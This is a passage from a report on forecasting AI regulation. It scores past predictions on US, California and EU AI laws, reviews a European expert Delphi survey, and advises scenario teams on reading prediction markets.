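| License required to train large models (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 43 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
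| Binding federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Final value | Not given | 1% | No | 0.00 |

The average score of about 0.07 looks excellent, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Two of the five forecasts are final values, recorded when most of the uncertainty had gone. The questions on licenses and on a federal law were also easy because new AI laws are rare, so anyone who always predicted that nothing would pass would have scored well on both. The veto forecast is more impressive, since a forecast at the 15 percent base rate would have scored 0.72 and one at the earlier market price of about 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

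A forecaster can also reason well and score badly. The forecaster who gave the revocation 0.45 would have scored 0.30, slightly worse than a coin flip. Scored separately, the election forecast gets 0.25 and the pledge forecast 0.01. A scenario team should care mostly about the pledge score, because it measures judgment about policy. If Trump had lost, nobody could have scored the pledge forecast.

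Linked events make a short record even less reliable. A forecaster who was sure in 2024 that Trump would win might have given a probability of 0.9 to each of five policy changes that only he would make. The forecaster's average score would be 0.01 if Trump won and made all five changes, and 0.81 if he lost. The five forecasts would amount to little more than one test of skill, because the election would have decided nearly all of them.

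### What experts expected

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff, for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They used a Policy Delphi, which surveys experts in several anonymous rounds to map their disagreements rather than reach one forecast. Twenty-two specialists answered the first round and 19 the second.

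Only 28 percent of the panel thought it likely or very likely that treaties or international bodies would provide robust AI governance by the end of the decade, and 37 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely, although 86 percent wanted it. Just 9 percent expected governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons within a few years. Ojanen and colleagues count this among the findings that events have since confirmed. The American export controls of June 2026 are some evidence against that, but they affected two models from one company.

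Thirty-four percent thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would be future-proof, 24 percent thought it wouldn't, and the rest were neutral. These answers can't be given Brier scores, because "likely" is not a probability and "future-proof" has no clear test. The main results include no question about whether the EU would postpone or weaken the Act. One question used the AI Liability Directive as an example of new legislation, but it was only about whether the EU should prefer updating older laws. The Commission announced the directive's withdrawal the following February.

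The panel did identify where the Act was weak, rating enforcement resources as the most important condition for keeping the law effective, ahead of its technical definitions. But it placed the standards process fifth of six, and late standards became the official reason for the delay. The panel also ranked the danger of stifling innovation last among seven emerging issues, yet concern about competitiveness helped drive the Omnibus. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, so the survey gathered little from the people who would soon lobby for a delay.

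### Did anyone foresee the turn of 2026?

It is hard to find a clear, dated prediction from before April 2026 that the Trump administration would tighten its own policy. One successful prediction from the preceding year was of a move in the opposite direction. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* follows up on this forecast, which was that Trump would sign an order against state AI laws. He did so in December 2025.

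The closest thing to a test is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covered 2026 and had 820 forecasters by July. It could resolve "Yes" only if a law or executive order imposed at least one new safety requirement on private developers or deployers. Manifold's copy of the question stood at 37 percent in January, with only three traders, and at 26 percent in May, with 34. Metaculus was at 21 percent in July. The estimates fell while federal policy was becoming stricter.

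The forecast fell partly because less of the year remained, but the question's wording explains more of the drop. The June order was voluntary, and Metaculus listed its "watered down" text as a reason for a lower forecast. The export controls wouldn't count either, because an agency imposed them under existing powers. Forecasters may have been right about this question, but a scenario team that relied on it would have missed the most important change in practice since 2024.

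Some people did expect California to return to regulation. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the governor's veto message as a sign that rules were coming, but expected them to target uses of AI rather than models. SB 53 instead targeted the developers of large models. A trader on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that the next bill would also be vetoed. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the market on a new law was still close to 50%.

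### Pledges, denials and surprises

The revocation was the most foreseeable reversal, because Trump had publicly promised it and could carry it out with a signature. A pledge is weaker evidence when other people have to agree to it. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for AI developers in 2024 and has still not introduced a bill. Denials can also be weak evidence. The Commission's spokesman ruled out delaying the AI Act, but the unfinished standards were a better guide to whether it would be delayed.

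Newsom had made no comparable promise about SB 1047, so forecasters had to judge his incentives, which they did well by late September. The House and the White House's technology advisers supported the moratorium, so its collapse was hard to predict even a week ahead. The 2026 reversal was the hardest to foresee from public commitments, because the administration had promised fewer burdens on developers. A scenario written in 2025 could have included it only as a possible response to an incident, with an uncertain date.

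### Using live forecasts

A scenario team should define its events first, then look for a forecasting question that matches them. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) lists a related question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 25 percent in late 2025. The event tree used a 0.4 chance of a binding testing law over nearly the same period. The Metaculus question is broader, since it also covers regulations and orders, and perhaps tests that companies run themselves, so a team that keeps 0.4 needs a reason for exceeding the Metaculus forecast. One plausible reason is that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, a year after that forecast. The team can check whether the live forecast has risen since.

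Conditional questions fit a branching scenario best, but they need the same scrutiny. The question mentioned above asked whether reporting duties for foundation models would remain in place at the end of 2025 if Trump won. On November 1, 2025, more than nine months after the federal duty had ended, 106 forecasters, possibly including bots, still put the probability at 15 percent. Either the wording allowed some other duty to count or many forecasts were out of date.

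Small prediction markets can move for no good reason. Orrery's *The market moved* records a seven-point fall in one day, to 23 cents, in a Polymarket contract on a US AI safety bill. The contract had a volume of about $151. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in March 2026. It had only six traders at the first date and 13 at the second. A team should look for an event that explains such a change before revising a scenario.

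The team should also save its own copy of each forecast, perhaps on the first day of every quarter, with the exact wording, the probability and the number of forecasters. Where no suitable question exists, it can write one and ask several informed people to answer it. The running example would need two questions. The first is whether, by the end of 2028, a federal law will require government testing before release. The second is whether officials will have delayed the release of another frontier model by then, which could happen even if Congress does nothing.
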